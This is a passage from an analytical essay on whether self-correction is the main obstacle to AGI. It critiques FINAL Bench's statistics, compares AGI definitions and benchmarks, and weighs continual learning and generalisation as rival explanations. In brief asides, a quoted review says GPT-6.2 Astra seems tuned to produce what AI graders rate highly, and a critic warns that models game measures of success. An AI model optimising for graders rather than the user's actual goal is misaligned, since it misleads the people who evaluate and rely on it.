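
The published scores also suggest that the averages cover 30 tasks. If each task receives one score in steps of 0.25, an average over 30 tasks must be a multiple of 1/120. Kimi K2.5's Error Recovery score of 0.450 is 54/120, and Claude Opus 4.6's Final Correctness score of 0.517 is 62/120, rounded. All 35 baseline axis scores for seven of the models fit this pattern. The ten scores for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 fit multiples of 1/116 instead, as they would if one task were missing. These fits would be very unlikely if the averages covered 100 tasks.

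The rise in Error Recovery is far too large for a small sample to explain. But with fewer tasks, the test could have missed a real change of a few hundredths in Final Correctness, in either direction. The smaller sample also makes it harder to know whether the results apply across all 15 domains.

The third finding of FINAL Bench is that harder tasks gain more from metacognition. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation between the baseline score and the gain was −0.777. Much of this correlation could come from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the final score minus the baseline score, so a task with a baseline score that is low by chance will tend to show a large gain.

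Let B be the baseline score, M the score with the scaffold, and k the spread of M divided by the spread of B. If B and M are completely unrelated, the correlation between B and the gain is

r = −1 / √(1 + k²)

If the baseline and final scores are equally spread out, r is −0.71. If the final scores are only 81% as spread out, r is −0.777. The final scores would naturally be less spread out, because the scaffold pushed nearly every response towards the top of the Error Recovery scale. Tasks with a baseline score of about 54 gained up to 23 points, while those at about 68 gained about 9, so both groups ended near 77.

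Tasks with low baseline scores gained more points, but when nearly all tasks end at a similar level, the ones that start lowest must gain the most. The same applies to the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest baseline score and the largest gain, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest baseline and the smallest gain. To test whether self-correction helps more with difficult problems, researchers would need a measure of difficulty separate from the baseline score, such as how often other models or people solve each task.

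### Saying, fixing and a weakness that one prompt removes

The strongest part of FINAL Bench is that it scores expressing doubt separately from acting on it. In the baseline condition, every model scored higher for Metacognitive Accuracy (0.694 on average) than for Error Recovery (0.302 on average). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that models can say they might be wrong but cannot fix their errors.

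The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the scores for describing uncertainty and correcting errors have no common unit. Many tasks also ask for confidence levels in both conditions, while only some ask the model to backtrack, so the baseline prompts requested expressions of doubt more consistently than corrections. This could also explain why the scaffold raised Error Recovery 15 times as much as Metacognitive Accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude from this ratio that the two abilities are independent, but the models may have just done more of what the new prompts asked for.

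*MetaLoop* provides better evidence for the distinction. Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 frontier models and 460 people on seven tasks that covered judging uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most models produced useful signals of confidence but did not act on them appropriately, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Only one model combined good calibration with rational betting.

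However, people also showed gaps between monitoring and control. They tended to be too afraid of losses, whereas models tended to be overconfident. People had a clear advantage only in recognising when a question needed clarification. Since human ability is the usual standard for AGI, a gap between knowing and acting cannot by itself separate models from general intelligence.

Petrova and colleagues used a different test, so their work does not replicate FINAL Bench. No independent replication seems to have appeared, although Asia Business Daily's *Vidraft Unveils AI Metacognition Evaluation Benchmark 'FINAL Bench'* reported that the benchmark's makers had released the tasks, scoring code and judges' prompts.

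The makers could also argue that the scaffold revealed a hidden ability. The leaderboard describes Error Recovery as "a latent capability" that models cannot activate without structured prompting. Tsui's experiments support a version of this, since adding the word "Wait" led models to correct many planted errors they had otherwise left alone. If a model can correct itself but rarely does so unprompted, users who never ask for a review will get worse answers than it could give, which would be a good reason to build review into the system.

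But a weakness that a standard set of prompts can remove seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to AGI. With the scaffold, Error Recovery rose to 0.835, the highest of the five axes on this test. If it had been the only missing requirement, adding the prompts would have been enough to bring the nine models to AGI. Such a large rise should also have produced many more correct answers if Error Recovery were the ability whose improvement helps most.

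The scaffold may have produced only the appearance of correction, and real self-correction might have improved the answers. If so, the 94.8% figure also measures the appearance and is no evidence of how much real self-correction would help. To support any claim about a bottleneck, the experiment would have to improve self-correction itself and compare the benefit with that of improving other abilities.

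### The July 2026 follow-up

A little over four months after FINAL Bench, its makers released Metacognition-Bench, which combines the 100 problems from FINAL Bench with 300 new ones. *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* (2026) introduces the benchmark and reports results for 24 models.

In the main test, each problem has four options: the right answer, a tempting trap and two other wrong answers. The *Metacognition Leaderboard* ranks models by "trap rate", which it defines as how often a model fails to choose the right answer. This is an ordinary error rate, since it counts all wrong answers and not just the trap.

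The top models had trap rates of 0.5% to 1.5%, or about two to six errors in 400 problems. *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* calls this a statistical tie, which is reasonable, since a model that made two errors could have a true error rate from about 0.1% to 1.8%. The leading three had 27 to 31 billion parameters, so avoiding these traps does not require an especially large model.

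These results undercut the idea that the traps reliably catch good models and so give them errors to recover from. Models might not avoid 99% of the traps in open-ended tasks, though, because recognising a right answer in a list of four can be much easier than producing one. The new test gives full credit for metacognition to a model that chooses the right answer immediately, whereas FINAL Bench could give the same behaviour a low Error Recovery score.

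A separate test measures how well a model's confidence separates right written answers from wrong ones. JGOS-31B-Citizen, which had the lowest trap rate, had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The makers also trained an adapter, a probe that estimates the probability that an answer is wrong. It raised JGOS's AUROC by 0.065, to about 0.57, which is still a weak signal.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the reported improvement in AUROC was 0.800. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model's own confidence must have scored 0.2 or lower. That is far worse than chance, and reversing the confidence scores would have given an AUROC of at least 0.8. This result may come from having only a handful of wrong answers, or from a fault in how the software read the confidence scores, as happened with GPT-oss-120B in Cacioli's atlas. The makers acknowledge that strong models produce few errors to measure, and that they calculated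 the improvements on only a third of the data.

The leaderboard also has a composite score, which adds a model's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems to any improvement from its adapter. Qwen3.5-27B scores 1.79 and JGOS scores 1.06. Most of the difference comes from how badly Qwen's own confidence performed before the adapter replaced it. The *Metacognition Leaderboard* describes the composite as "metacognition once our adapter is applied", but a model can rank higher on it by being worse at recognising its own errors.

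## From a test score to a claim about general intelligence

A metacognition ranking does not measure metacognition if a model can rank higher by being worse at recognising its own errors. Such a ranking lacks construct validity, which is psychologists' term for how well test scores reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. A spelling test read aloud in a noisy room has little construct validity, because pupils with poor hearing lose marks on words they can spell.

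A score can support the claim that self-correction is the bottleneck only if the test measures self-correction, better self-correction improves performance on other tasks, and it does so more than the same effort spent on knowledge or reasoning would. FINAL Bench had problems with the first condition, but even a perfect test of self-correction would not show whether the other two hold.

Even the first condition is hard to meet, because researchers test metacognition in very different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore asks what the model monitors in each finding, how researchers know this, and whether the model uses the result to steer its next steps. The answers would differ for two recent benchmarks. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 200 multiple-choice questions on "meta-monitoring". If a model reaches the right result but misidentifies which conditions in the problem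 were relevant, this counts as poor monitoring. *MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models on 5,000 questions and 597 agentic tasks, and reported a gap between what models know about their own abilities and what they do. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, and neither score would measure how many of its wrong answers it can correct.

Testers can check for some of these problems in advance. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) includes conditions in each task that separate real competence from shortcuts. A test of self-correction could similarly include some correct answers, so that a model that always announces a correction would lose points.

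### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, but most of the tests it requires do not exist yet. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from research on people. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

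The framework lists ten metacognitive abilities, of which four concern self-knowledge, four monitoring and two control. Self-correction covers two of the ten, noticing errors and correcting them. Even a perfect test of self-correction would leave out most of the faculty, including judging how well one has learned something new and remembering where a piece of information came from. The boundaries between faculties are also unclear. Burnell and colleagues note that some researchers count metacognitive control as an executive function, and that self-knowledge could be a special case of knowledge about the world.

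They propose measuring each faculty with a varied set of tasks. Developers should not see the tasks beforehand, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

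The result is a profile that gives, for each faculty, the share of the people the system outperformed. A system might outscore 95% of adults on reasoning but only 30% on metacognition, and an average of the two would hide the weakness. Burnell and colleagues also want each figure reported with its uncertainty, since badly worded prompts and random variation between runs can change a score.

A low score for metacognition would not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the human median on any faculty as having significant weaknesses. But half of all people score below the median on metacognition, and at least as many score below the median on one or more of the ten faculties. Most people could not meet the framework's stricter profiles.

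Burnell and colleagues acknowledge two problems that bear directly on the bottleneck claim. Existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, as well as in attention, learning and social cognition, and researchers "still have much to learn" about how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They see good theoretical reasons to think that all ten faculties matter. For instance, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks. But they say that this still needs evidence, and without it nobody can rank the faculties by importance.

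Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools and instructions, because users never interact with the model alone. By this rule, adding a review step like the one in FINAL Bench to a product would improve the product's metacognition without changing the model. They acknowledge that this is odd and compare it to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The rule also makes it harder to tell whether self-correction comes from the model's own judgement or from an outside check, since a coding system might find its errors by running tests.

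The framework covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. On a test in this style, a model that silently corrects a slip would score the same as one that never makes it. This is reasonable for comparing systems with people, but a developer deciding whether to work on accuracy or on correction needs to tell the two models apart.

### A definition of AGI that leaves metacognition out

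*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but metacognition is not one of them. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The ten parts come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different tests are related. Each part is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

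| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed the same two totals in August 2026, and no scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. The table shows how this definition describes a gap, but not how large the gap is today.

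Self-correction has no obvious place in it. The reasoning domain includes "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's answers. That feedback comes from outside the model, so the task does not measure intrinsic self-correction. Memory retrieval includes avoiding made-up facts, which rewards a model for not making an error in the first place. The storage domain includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later, but there the user has already found the mistake.

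A model that caught more of its own mistakes might still score higher in several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would count those gains under mathematics or reasoning, because it treats self-correction as a way to get answers right. An earlier Google DeepMind definition, quoted by Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, requires "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones". Whether metacognition is required for AGI or is at most helpful therefore depends on the definition, whatever experiments find.

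*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain scheme with fixing its list of domains in advance, so that nobody can declare AGI based on a few favourable ones. But it notes that the definition does not specify whether performance with special prompting counts. This could decide the result for self-correction, since some models leave most planted errors in place until someone adds the word "Wait".

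The way a scheme combines its scores also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues add the domain scores, so a one-point gain counts the same in any domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles. The choice of formula alone can make a low score a bottleneck. Suppose a system scores 80 for knowledge, 80 for reasoning and 20 for self-correction, and its developer can add 10 points to one of them. If the scores are added, the total rises by the same amount whichever one the developer picks. If uneven profiles are penalised, raising self-correction improves the overall score most.

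| How the three scores combine | Overall score now | Gain from +10 in knowledge | Gain from +10 in self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 50.4 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The system has no bottleneck if the overall score is the average, but if it is the lowest score, self-correction is the only thing worth improving. The system is the same in every row, so only the formula causes these differences. GPT-5's overall result in 2025 would have been zero under the geometric mean or the lowest score, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. A claim about leverage therefore needs a measure of overall performance that doesn't depend on a chosen formula for combining the parts, such as the share of a broad range of real tasks that a system completes.

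### The Kaggle hackathon

To fill the gaps in their framework, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, anyone could submit a benchmark in one of five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

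The results came out on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints that another winner was obviously AI-generated. AI authorship wouldn't necessarily make that benchmark bad, but winning a prize doesn't establish any benchmark's construct validity.

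*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 0.58, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest with 0.30. A designer can lower every score by choosing harder items, so a top score of 0.58 doesn't by itself show that even good models have weak metacognition. The framework calls for human baselines for this reason. If most adults scored 0.5 on the same items, 0.58 would indicate relatively strong metacognition.

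zxsimon and a partner entered both the metacognition and executive functions tracks, and won a prize in the second with Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In its farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy.

In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote "This was a critical mistake", then "I must finish what I started", and kept building until it had missed its last chance to switch to gathering. Haiku had noticed the error, located it and named the better choice, so in Nelson and Narens's terms it failed at control rather than monitoring. One transcript cannot show how common this is, but it is a clearer case of failed self-correction than a low correction score, because Haiku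 had the knowledge it needed to correct itself.

Turn Bench also produced the opposite failure, too much checking. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn, but then retested its other creatures to confirm they were worse. It settled on the best match-up only around turn 13, just as the rules reversed. The extra checking made it lose, so a benchmark that rewards visible checking would have rated its play too highly.

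The judges rewarded these games as a test of executive functions, but Haiku's failure fits the framework's description of metacognitive control just as well. It could also reflect poor planning or the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. When a failure could come from any of several faculties, a low score doesn't show which one to improve.

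zxsimon is frank about the limits of Turn Bench. The five people who tried the games found them trivial, but that is a very small human baseline. A score also depends on how well the prompt brings out what the model can do, so zxsimon would prefer to test each model with many prompts. And there is no reason to assume that doing well at farm games carries over to useful work. Psychologists have spent decades linking people's test results to their success at work, and little such evidence exists for language models.

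Google DeepMind and Kaggle have since tried another approach with a benchmark of 544 prompts, introduced on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026). Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, whereas most benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve. This could help find errors that self-correction might be able to fix. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten evidently has the knowledge, so its one wrong answer is a slip. If it is wrong all ten times, checking its answer will probably not help.

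### Why benchmark scores rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this with a general factor, called g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

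The research group Epoch AI has found a similar pattern in AI models. Those that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on many others. The cause may be different. More computing power, better data and better training methods usually improve a model in many ways at once, so newer models beat older ones on almost everything.

This makes the effect of any one ability hard to isolate. Suppose that every benchmark score is a mixture of a model's general level g and something specific to that benchmark:

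score = λ × g + specific part

Here all the scores have the same spread, the specific parts are unrelated to one another, and λ is the correlation between the score and g. If λ is 0.9 for both a test of self-correction and a test of legal reasoning, the correlation between the two tests is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The self-correction score therefore predicts the legal reasoning score very well, although in this example self-correction has no effect on legal reasoning. A spelling test with the same λ would predict it equally well.

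Researchers might try to control for g by comparing models with the same score on a third benchmark, such as mathematics. If that benchmark's λ is also 0.9, the correlation between self-correction and legal reasoning falls only to 0.45, because one benchmark is an imperfect measure of g. Comparing models with the same average score on ten such benchmarks would reduce it to 0.09. A study that adjusts for a single measure of skill could therefore report a sizeable effect of self-correction where none exists.

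Self-correction may still be important despite the common factor. If better self-correction raised performance on every task, it would make scores rise together. Scores would also rise together if larger models were better at everything, including self-correction. Correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experiment would have to change self-correction while holding other abilities fixed.

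### Evidence that would identify a bottleneck

Liu and colleagues wrote in their July 2026 survey that it was not yet clear how metacognitive abilities could advance AI systems' fundamental capabilities. The most direct way to find out would be to improve a model's self-correction and then test the model on tasks that were not used in the improvement.

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, ran a small, partial version of this experiment. Their prompts, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking, made two models with 8 billion parameters plan their answer, monitor each step and evaluate the result. Annotators compared 580 pairs of responses from one model, Qwen3-8B, without knowing which prompt had produced which response.

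With the new prompts, Qwen corrected 50.0% of its errors, compared with 16.3% under the other prompts. Based on the error rates Elenjical and colleagues report, that is about 12 of 24 errors versus 7 of 43. Most of the difference came from diagnosing the mistake. Under the other prompts, Qwen explicitly acknowledged an error in 51.2% of cases but diagnosed it correctly in only 27.9%. With the new prompts, it correctly diagnosed 58.3%.

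If self-correction were holding Qwen back, its accuracy should have risen widely. The table gives the percentage of right answers on five benchmarks.

| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Plan, monitor, evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 55.5 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Writing short programs | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Questions that invite a common false answer | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
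| Competition mathematics | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The largest gain over direct answers was in programming, but asking the model to work step by step helped more than twice as much there. The other changes were about one point or less. Llama 3 8B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 80.7% to 69.6% on school mathematics, perhaps because the long instructions distracted it.

These results are only weak evidence against the idea that self-correction limits everything else. The annotators judged responses from just two of the benchmarks, so Qwen may not have corrected more errors on the rest. The models had at most 2,048 tokens for each response, which is very little for a reasoning model on competition problems. The prompts changed planning as well as correction, so even a large gain would not have shown which one caused it.

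The training experiments described earlier come closer in some ways. Gandhi and colleagues greatly improved a model's score by teaching it to check its work, but they taught and tested the habit on the same number game. Tsui found that examples of correction from outside mathematics helped a model correct mathematical errors. This shows that the habit can transfer, but not that it makes a model better at law, planning or science. A fuller experiment would teach one copy of a model to correct errors in one field, train a second copy for just as long without corrections, and compare the two on a wide range of other tasks.

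Researchers can also compare models of similar skill without modifying them. If two agents make errors equally often but one repairs more of them, it should complete more long tasks. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a method that could be used for this comparison. It would score agents separately on their use of context, memory, tools and planning, and on how well they monitor and regulate a whole task. To test monitoring, for example, a researcher would give an agent tasks of varying difficulty, some unsolvable, and check whether it recognised its failures without prompting.

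Upreti and colleagues expect that agents with equal overall scores will have different profiles, and that the profiles will predict different failures in use, but they test neither prediction. Duan and colleagues found a link between recovering from errors and completing tasks, but it does not settle whether the predictions are right, because the tasks varied in difficulty.

A comparison of this kind needs many models. If the true correlation between repair and success among equally skilled models were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. *MIRROR* tested 16 models, which is enough to reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.65 or more. Models from the same company also share data and training methods, so 85 models would provide less information than 85 independent ones.

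Neither kind of study would establish a bottleneck unless it also compared self-correction with other uses of the same resources. If teaching correction raised scores on every task by 3 points, but spending the same money on knowledge raised them by 5, developers would do better to spend it on knowledge. No one seems to have published such a comparison across a broad range of tasks. Kumar and colleagues made a narrower one in mathematics, where training a model in correction helped slightly more than training only its first answer, but the model had to write every solution twice.

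To settle the question for one model, a developer could train three copies on the same budget of computation and staff time, giving one extra training in correction, another extra knowledge and the third extra practice in reasoning. The developer would then test all three on the same unseen tasks, with the same computation per answer. Self-correction would be the bottleneck if the copy with extra correction training improved most. The developer would have to repeat the experiment with later models, because a copy that has learned to repair most of its errors has less to gain from more of the same training.

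## Other accounts of what limits large models now

An experiment that compares extra training in correction, knowledge and reasoning would leave out the abilities that many researchers consider most important. Some say models can't learn on the job or learn well from few examples. Others think models need a better grasp of how the world works, or better judgement about which research to pursue. Still others doubt that any single ability is missing.

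All of these accounts have to be consistent with how quickly models improved in 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whatever ability models still lack did not prevent a 16-fold rise in 13 months, although it may explain why Fable 5.2 still failed almost 60% of the projects.

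The failures of the 2025 agents included poor workmanship, missing parts and corrupt files. An agent that opened its files before delivering them would notice many of these faults, so the index is some evidence that self-correction matters. But an agent can notice that a drawing looks amateurish and still lack the skill to draw a better one.

### Metacognition as the missing piece

The account closest to FINAL Bench's is about how agents learn. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that to keep improving with little human help, an AI agent would need "intrinsic metacognitive learning", the ability to evaluate and adapt the way it learns. They divide this into knowing one's abilities, tasks and learning strategies; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating whether the plan is working. For example, an athlete taking up a new sport knows that she has endurance but lacks agility,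 chooses drills to suit, tracks how many of her passes succeed, and finds a coach when practising alone stops helping.

In most self-improving AI systems, people do this work in advance. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model attempts problems with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model does not choose the problems or check whether the method is helping. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, does more of the work itself. It tracks its skills, stores new ones as short programs, and picks its next goal. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by experts, but it could not change its method of learning.

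Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops like these to fail in two situations. The first is a change of domain, since a loop that depends on known answers can't teach fine motor skills. The second is when a model's ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to judge solutions, so that training on its own work brings less and less benefit. If they are right about the second, weak self-checking would limit future progress even for a model that performs well today.

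The metacognitive account includes the self-correction claim but goes further. A model that changes a wrong product from 398 to 408 has corrected one answer. A metacognitive learner would also notice that it often gets two-digit multiplication wrong and arrange to practise it. There is little evidence that this wider ability is needed. Voyager's results come from one game, and no experiment in the paper compares the effect of improving metacognition with that of improving knowledge or reasoning.

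The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Developers still made rapid progress with training loops that people had designed, but AI systems are also taking over part of the design work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work includes deciding what the next model should practise, models have taken over some of the planning from people, as Liu and van der Schaar recommended.

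In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI research has neglected the metacognitive skills that help people act wisely. They use "wisdom" to mean the ability to handle problems that have no clean solution because the goal is ambiguous, the situation is new or nobody can calculate the outcome. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, and metacognition helps them decide which rule to trust, when to admit ignorance and when to consider someone else's point of view.

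Reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, fit this description well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants, and it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), reports that Theo Browne, an early tester, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever. Browne also praised Astra as an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss.

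These are a few users' first impressions, but they count against a simple version of the self-correction claim. Astra was good at finding errors in work but still frustrated them. A model can misunderstand a task and then check its answer perfectly against that misunderstanding. Self-correction would therefore be part of wisdom in Johnson and colleagues' sense, but improving it would not be enough to make a model wise.

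Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, offers a reason to doubt that metacognition needs special attention. When he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in his youth, he concluded that the secret of intelligence would have much to do with self-reference. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) considers this one of the most important wrong ideas in history. He argues that AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge", and that nobody had to build self-reference into their networks or their training. They learned to talk about themselves as a by-product of training on text about everything else.

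Aaronson's argument is stronger against designing metacognition as a separate part than against its importance, because an ability that arises as a by-product can still be the one whose improvement would help most. Aaronson is also writing about self-reference, and a model can discuss its own nature fluently without catching its mistakes. In the first comment on the post, Alexis Hunt objects that developers train models under the supervision of other models, which is at least a limited form of "external introspection". DeepSeek went further by directly rewarding its proof-writing model for assessing its own proofs accurately. Finally, Aaronson's evidence comes from well-defined tasks, while Johnson and colleagues are concerned with tasks that are not well defined.

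### Learning that outlasts the conversation

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that models' usefulness at work is limited most by their inability to retain what they learn from mistakes. A good employee becomes valuable over months by absorbing feedback and learning from failures. A model can use a correction while it remains in the conversation, but its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not change. Even if it notices and repairs a mistake, it is likely to make the same one the next day.

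Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and sending them away at their first mistake. The next student tries to play from the teacher's notes on what went wrong, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

This ability is called continual learning, and it is a rival to self-correction because a developer could improve either one alone. For example, two agents might each make 20 mistakes in their first month in a job. Agent A repairs three-quarters of its mistakes before anyone sees them but never learns from them. Agent B repairs none but learns enough from its manager's complaints to halve its mistakes each month.

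| Mistakes left in the work | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 6 | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Agent B | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 40 |

Agent A is better for a short project, and agent B is better for a job that lasts more than about eight months. Most tests of AI systems consist of short, separate tasks, so they would favour agent A.

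Developers have two main ways to make a lesson last. They can leave the weights alone and give the agent a store of notes, tools or revised instructions, such as Voyager's library of skills. Notes are easy to add and undo, but the agent has to decide what to write down, find it at the right moment and apply it properly. Developers can also change the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that read a passage, wrote its own training material about it and then trained on that material. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it took in more passages, it became worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

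The Remote Labor Index shows how far agents can get without a full solution. But its projects suit agents because each comes with its own brief and ends on delivery, so the agent doesn't need to remember a client's preferences from months earlier. An employer therefore can't infer much from a score of 41.3% about how the agent would compare with a person in their second year in a job.

In November 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind. He now thinks that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that by 2030 AI will at least match the best experts in every field. His forecast changed more than his view of current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical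 problems, but "it can't be my video editor".

Patel now argues that models may be able to invent continual learning without having it themselves. AI research has many measures of success that a program can compute, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Systems already good at checkable work could therefore search for better learning methods, as they have searched for proofs. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work of building AGI is defining good measures, which is hard without giving models something they can game. Patel replies that researchers already have some good measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

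If Patel is right, the ability that limits today's models in ordinary jobs need not be the one that limits AI development. An AI video editor could mainly lack continual learning, while the speed of progress towards continual learning depends on how well models write code and run experiments. FINAL Bench's slogan also does not separate what limits a model from what limits progress towards AGI, though the two may differ.

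### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks a deeper problem underlies several of these weaknesses. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people. They need far more examples to learn something, and what they learn carries over less well to new situations.

He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 and does nearly as well in contests. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on enormous numbers of contest problems. That would explain how a model can excel on a benchmark but disappoint in practical use.

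Sutskever also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug is there, fixes it and introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it brings back the first. FINAL Bench would count this as a failure of self-correction. On Sutskever's account, the model fails because it doesn't understand the program well enough to find a repair that works, and asking it to review its code again won't give it that understanding.

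This view fits the earlier finding that Gemma 3 27B usually replaced the trivia answers it had flagged as wrong with other wrong ones. It fits less well with the results from the models that repaired planted errors after the word "Wait", since those models must already have had the necessary knowledge.

Monitoring also plays a part in Sutskever's account. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn of the wheel, partly because learners can sense how well they are doing. Sutskever relates this to a value function, the AI term for an estimate, made partway through a task, of how well it will turn out. A system with a good value function can abandon a bad approach early. Better generalisation and better self-monitoring might therefore be partly the same improvement.

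The best evidence against Sutskever's view so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. At its highest reasoning setting, it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

Six days after that article appeared, Patel still named fast mastery of new video games as one of the key ways people differ from current AI. Both claims could be true, because ARC games are small and self-contained, while a commercial game may take dozens of hours and contain many kinds of challenge. The comparison also counts only actions, not how much Astra reasoned between them or how much data it had learned from beforehand. And because these 25 games were public, developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

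Researchers also disagree about how long the weakness will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that limits such as data inefficiency would "melt away" soon after AI research is automated. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects slower progress overall, but still thinks AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027.

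### Models that predict the world

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors was meant to clear the way for a different design. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action. In simple form, the prediction is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

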